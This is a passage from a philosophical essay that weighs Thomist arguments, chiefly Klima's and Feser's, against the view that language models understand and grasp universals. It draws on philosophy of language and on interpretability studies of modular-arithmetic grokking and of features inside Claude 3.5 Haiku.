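Evidence can help here only if it supports one of these claims without assuming another. There is good evidence of that kind that models have no immaterial power. Engineers who keep a model's weights, the text it received and the random numbers that picked its tokens can repeat the calculation exactly and get the same answer. In principle, a person could do the calculation on paper. Since the arithmetic accounts for every word, an immaterial power would have nothing left to do. Such a power might still exist without affecting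 the arithmetic, but Aquinas's rule gives us no reason to believe in a power that has no acts. Stump's principle doesn't support one either, because the model does everything by carrying out the steps of the calculation.

Nobody has explained human speech in terms of the brain in nearly this much detail, so a Thomist can treat people and models differently here without special pleading.

This counts heavily against Lazzari's conclusion 4, but it doesn't show which premise is false. Perhaps chatbots don't know universals, or perhaps knowing universals doesn't require an immaterial power. We need evidence about what models grasp to decide between these possibilities.

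Verrill (2023), a Dominican writing in *Comment*, connects the immaterial intellect with the ability to recognise when a conclusion must follow from its premises. He would not expect something entirely material to do this in every situation. The version of ChatGPT he tried struggled with it, especially when an argument was valid but unsound. In "All mammals lay eggs, dogs are mammals, so dogs lay eggs", for example, the conclusion follows although the first premise is false. Verrill added that if later versions mastered the skill, they would challenge the traditional arguments for an immaterial intellect.

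Current models handle such examples easily, and they have written long mathematical proofs that a computer has checked step by step. They may still make mistakes, so a strict reader could say they haven't mastered the skill "in every situation". But people make mistakes too, particularly when a valid argument has a conclusion they know to be false, and Verrill doesn't conclude from this that human intellects are material.

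*Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (2025) sets a different standard, insight, which it says a model might lack even if it had picked up a sound rule of inference from billions of pages of text. Similarly, a student who has memorised a rule and one who sees why it works may write the same thing in an easy exam. A teacher can tell them apart by asking for an explanation, changing the example, or offering a version of the rule with a subtle fault in it. If insight shows itself in this way, we can test models for it too. If it need not show itself in anything a speaker does, a doctor's patients cannot tell that she has it.

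A test for universals could follow the same pattern. Suppose we invent a category that no book mentions, the "brell", which is any object that works only when two people use it at the same time. We then ask a model whether a seesaw is a brell, whether a violin is, and how to change a seesaw so that it is no longer one. Resemblance won't help the model much, because a seesaw looks nothing like a tug-of-war rope. Researchers could also search the network for a feature that responds to all kinds of brells, and check whether suppressing it makes the answers worse.

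Success would support the claim that models know universals, without any assumption about what matter can do. Klima could still reply that the generality is secondary and comes from the people who wrote the definition. But he could no longer point to anything that the model fails to do, so his whole case would rest on the premise that nothing material can carry a universal. Verrill expected good performance to threaten that premise.

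### The case without an immaterial power

Secular defenders infer intelligence from performance, as everyone does with other people, and see no need to add anything immaterial. A prominent example is the *Nature* article by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, all of the University of California San Diego. Johnson, who described the article for the university, explains that they look for breadth, which means ability in many areas such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and for depth, which means doing well in those areas rather than just passably.

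They also say that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, since people make mistakes and have false memories. It doesn't require mastery of everything, a mind organised like a human one, or a capable body. On the last point, they mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In March 2025, researchers at the same university found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The middle tier is winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and his colleagues credited models with the lower two tiers, and models' results in mathematics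 since then bear on the top one. They conclude that if individual human beings have general intelligence, current models have it too.

Feser's reply concentrates on the way Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence in terms of cognitive tasks. He thinks the definition may be circular, because people often use "cognitive" for tasks that take intelligence. He also complains that it fits imitations of intelligence, and compares Chen and his colleagues to a miner, who can't define gold as a yellow metal and then use that definition to show that he hasn't dug up pyrite. He further objects that the definition lists skills that follow from intelligence instead of saying what intelligence is. When Chen and his colleagues say that an intelligent system need not be built like a human being, Feser asks where the limit lies, since someone could use the same words to argue that a stone is intelligent.

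The circularity is easy to repair. A list of tasks such as proving theorems, diagnosing patients and translating poems would also exclude the stone, and nobody needs a definition of intelligence to recognise those tasks.

Feser's comparison with gold helps his opponents more than he allows. People traded gold for thousands of years before anyone knew about atoms. They had a rough description and some good samples, and chemists later studied the samples to find out what gold is. Chen and his colleagues likewise say that "paradigm cases" fix how much breadth and depth is enough, and human beings are the obvious paradigm. The miner can also test his lump for properties that his definition leaves out. Pyrite is harder than gold and much lighter, and it leaves a dark streak on unglazed porcelain, while gold leaves a yellow one. If his lump behaved like gold in every test he could think of, he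 would be right to treat it as gold.

Feser mentions that unusual uses of words can cause AI programs to make mistakes, but his case depends on his argument from the machine's method, not on such tests. Without that argument, a Thomist has little basis for objecting when someone infers a power from a list of acts, because Aquinas infers powers from acts too.

The *Nature* article remains open to attack where Chen and his colleagues call intelligence "a functional property", meaning that it consists in what a system does, not what the system is made of. Aquinas would say that only something immaterial can do what intelligence does. A long list of completed tasks is strong evidence that models are capable, but it is evidence against Aquinas only for someone who already agrees that these tasks require real understanding and that the machine has nothing immaterial in it.

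### Whether borrowed meaning rules out belief

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from the observation that if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells you that the answer is Paris. They argue that abilities like these come in a network, so they also credit ChatGPT with beliefs, goals and knowledge, and conclude that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They don't rely on a definition of intelligence, and they say that their argument doesn't presuppose functionalism, the view that mental states consist in what they do. They are far more confident of the observation than of any philosophical theory, including those they use to defend it.

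They accuse sceptics of two common mistakes. One is to describe how a model works and then add the word "just", as in "just autocomplete". A van Gogh is pigment in oil, but it isn't *just* pigment in oil. Similarly, arithmetic accounts for every word a model writes, which rules out an extra, immaterial cause, but doing that arithmetic may still amount to understanding. The other mistake is to treat poor performance as proof that there is no mind. Small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and we don't doubt that they have thoughts. By this standard, ChatGPT's trouble with Verrill's arguments in 2023 was never good evidence that it understood nothing.

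The objection closest to the Thomist one is that models have only derived intentionality, the modern name for borrowed meaning. The American philosopher John Searle explained the idea with three sentences about thirst. If I say that I am thirsty, I report a real desire to drink. If I say that my lawn is thirsty, I am using a figure of speech. The French sentence "J'ai grand soif" does mean "I am very thirsty", but only because French speakers use it that way. According to the objection, a model's internal states have only this borrowed kind of meaning, and nothing whose states are like that can have beliefs.

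Cappelen and Dever answer that people also borrow the content of their thoughts. They imagine a woman, Alex, who thinks that quarks, the particles that make up protons, come in three colours. She can think this because she learned some of the language of physics, and her thought is about quarks because the words she learned were already about them. They argue that even the beliefs she forms by seeing and hearing get their content from outside her, since evolution selected her senses to represent certain things. This is an example of externalism, the view that what a thought is about depends partly on things beyond the thinker. Externalists don't deny that Alex has beliefs, so the outside origin of a model's content can't show that the model has none.

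Cappelen and Dever also consider ways to distinguish Alex from ChatGPT. If the difference is that Alex could choose to give a word an unusual meaning, they reply that a model can do that too, when asked. If her beliefs must have intrinsic intentionality, meaning that is not borrowed, simply because they are beliefs, then a model's beliefs must have it too. A critic can reverse this last reply, as Klima reversed Lazzari's premise, and say that models have no beliefs because all their meaning is borrowed. To resist this, Cappelen and Dever have to rely on their opening observation that everybody sees ChatGPT give the right answer. "It understands the question" is the natural way to describe this, and a critic should have a reason for rejecting it, but natural descriptions can be wrong. For example, people in the 1960s confided in ELIZA, although it was a simple program that turned their own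 sentences into questions.

Their point about origins is stronger, and Aquinas should accept most of it. In his account the form of a dog comes to the child from the dog, so knowledge normally gets its content from outside. The doctor has probably never seen a molecule of insulin and learned most of what she knows about it from books and teachers, but that knowledge is now her own.

But a meaning can depend on other minds for more than its origin. Physicists gave Alex the means to think about quarks, and she can now do so without anyone interpreting her thoughts, whereas the words in a book still need a reader. So a Thomist can agree that Alex borrowed her thought and still deny that a model is in her position. Cappelen and Dever's argument about origins doesn't show whether a model's dog feature, which works without a reader, is more like Alex's thought or the metal strip in a thermostat.

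## Positions between the book and the knower

Klima and Feser class the language model with the textbook, and Cappelen and Dever class it with the doctor. Other writers think it belongs with neither. Some hold that a model's sentences mean something even if nothing in the machine means anything by them. One can also compare the model to an animal, which perceives and reacts without understanding, or treat it as a work of human art.

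### Meaning without a mind behind it

An ant crawling over sand might happen to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned", but it would not have written anything about Nero. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, asks whether a model's output is meaningful in a way the ant's trail is not. He thinks the answer depends on what it takes to use a word with its meaning, and that people have been wrong to look for it in theories of how thoughts come to be about things.

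Grindrod concedes that models do poorly when judged by theories of thought. On a widely held version, a state inside a frog is about flies only if flies help cause it and the frog has a function directed at flies, which evolution gave it. He doubts that predicting text gives a model any function directed at the world, because a model could learn to predict an artificial language whose words stood for nothing. Later training on people's ratings might supply such a function, but he considers that training too marginal to make the difference. That view was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now, when developers train models extensively on problems with checkable answers.

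For words, Grindrod turns first to the British philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that a community keeps a shared body of information about whatever it has a name for. Producers can meet the bearer of the name and add to the information, while consumers only take it from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we can still talk about Aristotle. Grindrod argues that models are consumers of every name they use, and that naming new things would take a producer. Their detailed and flexible answers about Aristotle show that they have stored the information.

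His other source is the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explains a word's meaning by its history. A bee's dance sends other bees to nectar because the dance corresponds to where the nectar is, and bees keep dancing because this works. Similarly, people keep using "dog" because speakers and hearers both benefit. Each use of the word gets its meaning from that history, whatever the speaker has in mind. The ant's trail is a coincidence and has no such history. A model writes "dog" because training made it sensitive to the circumstances in which people have used the word.

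Evans's theory is harder for a model to satisfy than Millikan's, because a consumer has to store information and work with it, which no book can do. Evans also thought a speaker must intend to take part in the practice of using a name, but Grindrod drops this condition. A Thomist could accept most of the Millikan version, which resembles Poinsot's lasting foundation for being a sign. But a Thomist would say the model's words have borrowed meaning, as a book's do, whereas Grindrod thinks the model uses them as an ordinary speaker does.

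Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, reaches a similar conclusion with less theory. Suppose someone who knows only which Swahili words are nouns and which are verbs says "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog is barking"). If the dog is barking, they have said something true without knowing what they said. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this a phatic act, which means uttering words as words of a particular language, in keeping with its grammar. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that the words they produce have their usual meanings. He leaves open whether models understand any of those words.

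Neither Grindrod nor Green requires anybody to have meant the sentence. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives people a role again, as designers. A father and son who are both called Samuel share an email account, and their bank's computer sends each of them a message addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to one of them, although no employee was thinking of either, because the standing purpose that the bank shares with its customers suffices. A thermostat that displays the temperature likewise displays a truth, because its makers designed it to. ChatGPT's designers built it to give true and relevant answers, so when it works as they intended, its names refer and its sentences are true.

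This account competes with that of the philosopher Steffen Koch, who argues that a model picks up a name as people do, by joining a chain of speakers that leads back to whoever first received the name. The essay objects that training treats texts only as data about which words follow which, as if someone counted the "and"s in a philosophy book. Some of the evidence for this is what ChatGPT wrote when asked how it works, but ChatGPT also wrote that its answers repeat published descriptions and don't come from introspection. The essay still gives human texts an essential role. It holds that if an accident produced an exact duplicate of a trained model, with no designers and no training, the duplicate's sentences would be neither true nor false.

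The Thomist comparison with a carpenter's saw lacked a principal cause, and the designers could fill that role. They may know little medicine, but that need not rule them out, since the makers of a thermostat don't know tonight's temperature either. The harder problem is that whether a model's sentences can be true depends too much on the designers' purpose. Suppose two teams train models on the same text, one to answer questions and the other only to find out how far the text can be compressed, and the two models come out identical. The same sentence about insulin would then be true from one model and neither true nor false from the other, which is hard to believe. Grindrod's account avoids this problem because the words have the same history in both models.

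### Whether words need an intention each time

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject all of these accounts. They argue that words have a meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that models lack them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is a woman called Sita, who sees something caught in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and supposes that she is talking about that, but most people would judge that what she said was false. If they are right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners understood it differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that when a model writes the same sentence with no intention, nothing determines which kind of bat the sentence is about.

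They extend this to every word. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker has to be using a particular one. In Britain, "There is something in the boot" is about a car, while in Canada it is about footwear. The speaker's intentions need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. When she says "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about the animal if the animal concept explains why she spoke.

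An opponent might say that speakers can refer to something with a word simply because they got the word from a community that uses it. A student who has read only a false statement about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano can still talk about Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with an example from the American philosopher Saul Kripke. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer using the name to talk about the emperor. A speaker must therefore intend to use the name as others did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that people who read a model's output pretend that a competent speaker produced it and supply the meaning themselves. They call this "ersatz meaning". Reading the output this way can still be a good way to learn. A reader who asked which mammals can fly will take "bat" to mean the animal and learn something true.

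The example of Sita is convincing about Sita herself, but the argument is weaker when applied to models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" in the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the list the network starts with, before its layers take account of the surrounding text. The layers then produce a different list for "bat" after a question about flying mammals than after one about cricket, and the difference affects what the model writes next. This comes close to what they describe as an implicit intention. They reply that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its numbers as standing for words. But this shows only that the network's design doesn't determine what the numbers are about, just as the design of a nerve cell doesn't determine what a person is thinking about.

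They also argue that if English words had different meanings but occurred in the same patterns, training would produce the same model, so the model cannot be responding to meaning. A photocopier would also make the same copy in both cases, yet they accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has the meaning Carson gave it. They can fairly reply that a copier preserves her text and a model doesn't, but then they are objecting that models change what they are given, rather than that models don't respond to meaning.

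Grindrod admits that ambiguous words, and words like "that", remain hard cases for him. He mentions the suggestion that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly allow that a model's use of "tall" might be "piggy-backing" on what the user wrote. Most of what a chatbot writes is a reply to somebody, so this exception could cover much of its output. It seems reasonable to accept that the model's sentence about insulin has its ordinary English meaning, and that some of its ambiguous sentences have no definite meaning. This doesn't make the model a knower, because a sentence can have a meaning its speaker doesn't know, as "Mbwa anabweka" does for Green's speaker.

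### Cognition like a sheep's

Aquinas thinks much cognition happens below the intellect. In question 78 of the first part of the *Summa*, he says that a sheep flees a wolf because it perceives the wolf as an enemy, not because of the wolf's colour or shape. A bird collects straw because it perceives the straw as useful for a nest, not because straw pleases its senses. No outer sense detects enmity or usefulness, so Aquinas gives animals a further inner sense, the estimative power. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Interior Senses*, he adds that memory stores what this power perceives. A note in *Of God and His Creatures*, an annotated translation of Aquinas's *Summa contra Gentiles*, says that animals, as Aquinas describes them, have memory, imagination, "a sort of judgement" and some power to direct themselves, but not intellect or free will.

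Human beings have a counterpart called the cogitative power, or particular reason. A sheep reacts by instinct, but people also compare particular cases. From many remembered cases, they build what Aristotle calls experience, and Aquinas assigns this work to the cogitative power. In Aristotle's medical example, someone who has seen a remedy help Callias, Socrates and several others with the same illness has experience. Someone who knows that it helps everyone of a certain constitution with that illness has grasped a universal. The first person may treat the next patient as well or better, but can't say why the remedy works.

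In *A Forgotten Sense, the Cogitative According to St. Thomas Aquinas*, the Thomist scholar Peghaire (1943) tried to revive interest in the cogitative power. *The Cogitative Power* (Barker 2020) describes functions ranging from perceiving threats to moral reasoning about individual actions. A post on the philosophy blog branemrys (2025) proposes that what Immanuel Kant called the understanding is this inner sense. If that is right, much of what philosophers have credited to the intellect might need only a power that works on particulars.

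Few Thomists seem to have applied this to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Christian Culture*, an essay in The European Conservative, is an exception. It compares training a network on pictures with teaching a child that Golden Retrievers and Dobermans are both dogs. The essay suggests that cognition at the level of the sheep and the wolf "seems feasible" for an advanced artefact, even if it has no real concepts.

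The essay doesn't develop the suggestion, but it is compatible with Aquinas's doctrine. He holds that the estimative power works through a bodily organ, so a Thomist could attribute something similar to a machine and still hold that the intellect is immaterial. The model would be like Aristotle's practitioner who has experience but no theory. It has been trained on millions of particular sentences and pictures, and it handles a new one by its likeness to them. This comparison also fits training better than the comparison with a book does, because a book doesn't improve at tasks.

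One objection is that a model has no senses and no bodily needs. The wolf is dangerous to the sheep because it can eat the sheep, but an overdose of insulin can't harm the model that warns against it. A defender might point out that a chess program avoids threats to its king, but the program pursues a goal that people gave it, while the sheep's fear serves the sheep's own life. Suppose a model controls a robot that must find its charger before its battery runs out. The robot would have sensors and something like hunger, but a flat battery might be bad only for its owner. Aquinas would ask whether the robot is a single thing with a good of its own or only an arrangement of parts.

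Aquinas's account of what the two powers perceive raises a deeper difficulty. In his commentary on Aristotle's *On the Soul*, he says that a sheep knows its lamb only as something to suckle, and grass only as something to eat. The human power, in a statement Barker quotes, grasps the individual "as existing under a common nature", so we see this man as a man. Aquinas says the human power can do this because its closeness to the intellect strengthens it. A model that labels a photograph "dog" is doing what people do when they see this man as a man. The animal power therefore seems too narrow to describe the model, but on Aquinas's account only a being with an intellect has the human one. Buridan, who thought that a thirsty horse wants water in general, would credit animals with more than Aquinas does.

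The comparison also doesn't easily account for the explanations a model gives. Aristotle's practitioner can't say why the remedy works, but a model can explain how insulin acts on cells and can write a long proof. A Thomist could answer that people wrote the explanations first. That answer treats the explanations as borrowed, which makes the comparison with animals unnecessary.

### The model as a work of art

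The same essay in The European Conservative discusses when something people make counts as a single thing. A house, like the carpenter's bed, is only an arrangement of materials. But the philosopher Michael Rota points out that Aquinas treats a loaf of bread as a substance, although a baker made it, because baking lets the ingredients' own natural principles produce something new. An ordinary computer looks more like a house, but the essay infers that an AI might become a substance if natural processes in its parts formed it, and suggests organic or quantum computers as possible cases.

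Clemens Cavallin, a Swedish scholar of religion, proposed in 2026 that AI should be understood through art (Latin *ars*) rather than as mere mechanism. He makes this proposal while discussing *Immortal Souls*, where Feser sets out his view of intelligence in detail. Aquinas uses *ars* for any skill of making, including shipbuilding and medicine, and defines it as right reason about things to be made.

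Aquinas's own writings offer a good argument for this approach. In the *Summa*, he explains that animals can act cleverly without reason because God's art directs them, as human art directs the movements of a clock. A clock keeps time because a clockmaker understood time, and a description of the gears alone leaves out why they are arranged that way. Aquinas also says that the power of an art exists in the craftsman's tool as colours exist in air, his standard example of intentional being. So even if Feser is right that each step of a model's calculation responds only to physical properties, the whole may still contain a great deal of intelligence that people put there.

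A carpenter, however, knows what a bench is before he starts building it, and no engineer planned the dog feature. Similarly, bakers made good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. In *Nature, humanity and technology*, Milbank, an Anglican theologian rather than a Thomist, goes further and argues that no artefact is entirely our own work, since nature has to allow it and can surprise the maker. He also describes the first making of any machine as the making of a particular work of art. Aquinas himself describes nature as a divine art within things, as if a shipbuilder could make timbers move themselves into the form of a ship. Training a network is a little like that, because the engineers set up a procedure and the procedure arranges the weights.

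Aquinas's account of art makes it hard to attribute intelligence to the model. He counts art among the virtues of the intellect, so it belongs to the clockmaker, not the clock. Epoché Magazine (2025) quotes the French Thomist Jacques Maritain's remark that "Art is an effect of the light of intelligence". If a model writes a good poem that nobody had thought of, a Thomist who agrees with Maritain again has to look for a principal cause. *Thomas Aquinas, Artificial Intelligence, and AI-Generated Music* (2026) considers instead whether such music can produce emotion and spiritual significance in its listeners. But birdsong can also move listeners, so their response doesn't show that the maker had any art.

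Cavallin's proposal therefore describes the model better than "mere mechanism" does, but on Aquinas's account of art it still classes the model with books rather than knowers. The comparison with animals attributes more to the model itself, but is harder to reconcile with what Aquinas says.

| View | Meaningful output | Sense-like cognition | Universals | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words keep their history (Grindrod) | Yes, through the language community | Not required | Only in what the words mean | Not required |
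| Designers' intentions | Yes, through the designers' purpose and the training text | Not required | Only in what the words mean | Not required |
| Animal-like cognition | Yes, but borrowed | Yes, if bodily needs are not essential | No | Only about particulars, as when a sheep takes a wolf as dangerous |
| Art, as Aquinas understands it | Yes, through the people who made it | Not required | Only in human minds | Only in human minds |

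## Whether anything material can represent a universal

Aquinas can attribute a sort of judgement to a sheep because the sheep deals only with particular animals, such as this wolf or this lamb, and he thinks a bodily organ is enough for that. But he denies that any bodily organ can represent what all wolves have in common. If he is right, no arrangement of chips can represent it either, however well a model answers questions about wolves.

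### The argument in three lines

Klima reduces Aquinas's argument to this:

1. If a natural representation is material, it is singular.
2. Some of the intellect's natural representations are not singular.
3. So some of the intellect's natural representations are not material.

A representation is singular if it presents a particular thing as that particular thing, the way a view of two dogs presents one on the left and one on the right. It is natural if causes, and not human agreement, connect it with what it represents. The requirement that a representation be natural exempts words. The printed word "dog" has only secondary universality, meaning that its generality comes from a human concept, so it isn't evidence that ink can represent a universal on its own. Concepts can't all get their generality from something else, because there must be a source that already has it.

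Few people would dispute that humans think about dogs in general, so the argument depends on the claim that a natural representation in matter must be singular. Klima bases this claim on how the senses work. When a child looks at two brown dogs, light from each falls on a different part of the retina, so where the activity occurs in the eye encodes where the dog is. The phantasm, which is in a bodily organ, keeps this information about place and so represents a particular dog. To represent what a dog is, the intellect has to leave that information out. Klima concludes that it can do so only if it has no dimensions, because a medium with dimensions would encode place again.

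Klima defended a longer version of the argument in a debate with Pasnau, published by the Society for Medieval Logic and Metaphysics (2001). He conceded that the link between matter and singularity may not be logically necessary, and claimed only natural necessity, the kind by which unsupported stones fall. That makes the claim easier to believe but also easier to refute, since one material thing with truly universal content would be enough to refute it.

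### The thirsty horse and the photographed egg

Buridan thought a horse's thirst was an example of something material that represents a universal. A thirsty horse wants water, not a particular bucket of it, and drinks from whichever bucket it finds first. The horse's appetite is a power of its body, so it seems that a bodily power can be directed at a kind of thing and not only at particular things. Buridan says the same of fire, which heats whatever comes near it.

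Klima answers that Buridan has confused being universal with being indifferent. A bucket of water will put out any small fire, but nobody thinks the water has a concept of fire. Similarly, the horse may react the same way to every bucket of water it sees without representing what all water has in common.

Klima compares the horse's perception to a photograph of an egg. The photograph may lack the detail to show which of two similar eggs it depicts, but it is still a picture of one egg, and the camera's record of the time and place could identify it. Nor does the photograph represent eggs in general, because a photograph of a marble egg might look exactly the same, and someone who has the concept of an egg knows that the marble one doesn't count. Klima says that even the egg's shape is not universal in the picture. A universal representation of the shape would be more like the formula for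 an ellipsoid, which gives exact information about every possible shape of that kind.

This answers Buridan well, because it shows that the horse can behave as it does without a universal. But it doesn't show that nothing material could have one.

### Whether a place and a history make a content singular

Pasnau suspects Aquinas of confusing what a thought is about with what the thought itself is like. A thought about an elephant need not be heavy, and a thought about all dogs need not itself be universal. Aquinas's own theory relies on this distinction, since an intelligible species is particular but represents dogs in general. The fourteenth-century Franciscan William of Ockham agreed that a universal is a single item in the mind. Klima (2011) quotes him in *Indifference vs. Universality of Mental Representation in Ockham, Buridan, and Aquinas* as saying that we call it universal because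 we can predicate it of many things. So a particular thing can have universal content, and a Thomist has to explain why a particular thing with a location can't.

The same ambiguity affects other versions of the argument. In *Comments on John Haldane's "The Soul"*, Pruss is sympathetic to Haldane's conclusion that the soul is immaterial, but he points out that one of Haldane's premises, "No materially instantiated property is universal", is false on one reading, since many material horses share the property of being a horse.

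Klima (2015), in *Universality and Immateriality*, tries to give the missing reason. He argues that material causes act at a place and a time, so each time matter re-encodes what the senses received, it also passes on the information about where and when. The result stays singular as long as only material causes are at work. He doesn't claim that the brain must contain a map of the scene.

Matter probably doesn't always do this. A turnstile at a museum moves a dial forward by one whenever a visitor pushes through. Each push and each movement of the dial happens at a particular place and time. By evening the dial reads 500, and it would read 500 whichever 500 visitors had come and in whatever order. The mechanism has passed on how many visitors there were but nothing about who they were. Their fingerprints might still be on the bar, but those are no part of what the dial represents, just as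 Klima doesn't count the camera's record of time and place as part of what the photograph shows.

In his 2022 paper, Klima allows that material processing can strip away more and more singular detail, but he says the result only looks universal. A photograph of an egg, however much detail it loses, is still a picture of the egg that was in front of the camera. On this account, the result is singular because of its history rather than its content. But suppose a child's concept of a dog began with a brown dog with a torn ear. If history were enough to make a content singular, the child's concept would be about that one dog. Klima replies that the agent intellect stands outside the chain of material causes and grasps what is common to all the cases. That may be true, but the reply assumes an immaterial power, so it can't help prove that one exists.

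Pasnau raised a related doubt about whether sight represents what makes a book this individual book. If someone replaced the book on his table with an exactly similar one, he would see no difference. Klima answers that if both books were on the table, Pasnau would see one here and one there, and that failing to notice a swap is a failure to recognise something, not to see it. This is a fair answer, but it makes singularity depend on information about position, which the turnstile discards.

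Pasnau said he had never seen an entirely persuasive argument from universal concepts, though he often felt that one was just beyond his grasp.

### A mind made of greys

Aquinas takes a related argument from Aristotle. The pupil of the eye has to be colourless to receive every colour, and a sick man with a bitter taste on his tongue can't taste sweetness. The intellect can know the nature of every kind of body, so it can't have the nature of any body itself.

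Pasnau replies that the forms by which a mind represents things need not be of the same kind as the things. He imagines a mind that works like black-and-white film and represents every nature by a pattern of greys. Such a mind must be able to take on different patterns, unlike overexposed film, but it can still be made of matter. He doubts that any mind works this way, but he sees nothing in Aquinas to rule it out. A language model works similarly, using lists of numbers instead of greys.

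One of Klima's two answers is that a finite brain would run out of states, because it would need a different one for each nature. But a person thinks of only finitely many natures in a lifetime, and even a small system can have a very large number of states. A row of 300 on-off switches can be set in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Klima's other answer adapts a paradox from Bertrand Russell. Some concepts represent themselves, as the concept of a concept does, and others, like the concept of a dog, don't. The concept of all the concepts that don't represent themselves leads to a contradiction, because it represents itself if and only if it doesn't. Klima avoids the contradiction by saying that this concept can't belong to the same range as the material forms it represents, so it must be immaterial. But nothing in the paradox involves matter. If we ask the same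 question about all concepts, including immaterial ones, the contradiction returns, so immateriality can't be what removes it.

### Three marks of a universal

Klima's reply to Buridan is more useful than these proofs because it gives conditions for a true universal that we can look for inside a machine. A true universal leaves out what is peculiar to individual cases, covers cases that nobody has met, and excludes things that merely look similar, such as the marble egg. Klima writes that abstraction sorts the essential from the accidental in a "massive database of singulars", so it is more than a loss of detail.

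*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that remains one of the clearest of its kind. The researchers trained a tiny network to add numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. It received two numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give their sum, starting again from 0 after 112. There are 12,769 such pairs, and the researchers trained it on 30 per cent of them. At first the network memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the pairs it had never received rose to nearly 100 per cent.

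When the researchers worked out how it did this, they found trigonometry. We can follow the method on an ordinary clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full circle and 60 degrees more, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network stores each angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and combines them by two rules from school trigonometry:

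cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 270 and 150 degrees, the first rule gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5, which is 0.5. The second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5, which is 0.87. Those are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the result. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which is too close for comfort. A hand that turns 150 degrees for each hour solves this problem, because the neighbours score badly on it:

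| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five such speeds. Removing those five left it no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

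This comes close to the formula that Klima contrasts with the photograph. The cosine and sine in the middle of the calculation are the same for 9 and 5 as for 10 and 4, so they keep nothing peculiar to either pair. The method also works for pairs that the network never received. The order of events also resembles Klima's description of abstraction. The network formed the general method while it still had the memorised answers, which were cleared away later by a pressure towards small weights that the researchers had built into the training.

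The example is limited because the network was trained on all 113 numbers, and only the pairs in the test were new. It can't add on a circle of 114 places, whereas a child who understands clocks can imagine one with thirteen hours. The task also doesn't properly test lookalikes, because it contains nothing like a marble egg.

An image generator has since learned the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a model that received numbers as pictures and had to produce a picture of their sum. It learned to encode the pictures as positions on circles and to combine them by the trigonometric rules. But the researchers traced this mechanism in a setting where each number had only one picture, so the result doesn't show whether the model would ignore the differences between two people's handwriting, as it would have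 to if it left out individual detail.

### Features in a large language model

A network with one task is much simpler than a model that can talk about dogs and insulin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a more readable network, with 30 million features, to imitate part of the model's calculation. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features had influenced which others. They then suppressed or strengthened those features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

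In one experiment, researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they classed as shared between languages, 20 were active for all three prompts. The researchers then suppressed the features for opposites and replaced them with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. So the synonym features don't depend on the English word "synonym" or on the look of any script.

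Three details qualify this result. The researchers had to raise the synonym features to six times their normal strength. Only 10 of the 27 shared features mattered enough to appear in the simplified graphs for all three languages. The shared features also had stronger links to English output words than to those in other languages, so English was in some sense the model's default.

Their study of addition better tests whether a feature covers new cases. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated that the sum was near 92, and separately worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts that don't mention addition. One was a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*,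 where the correct year was 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model wrote 1998.

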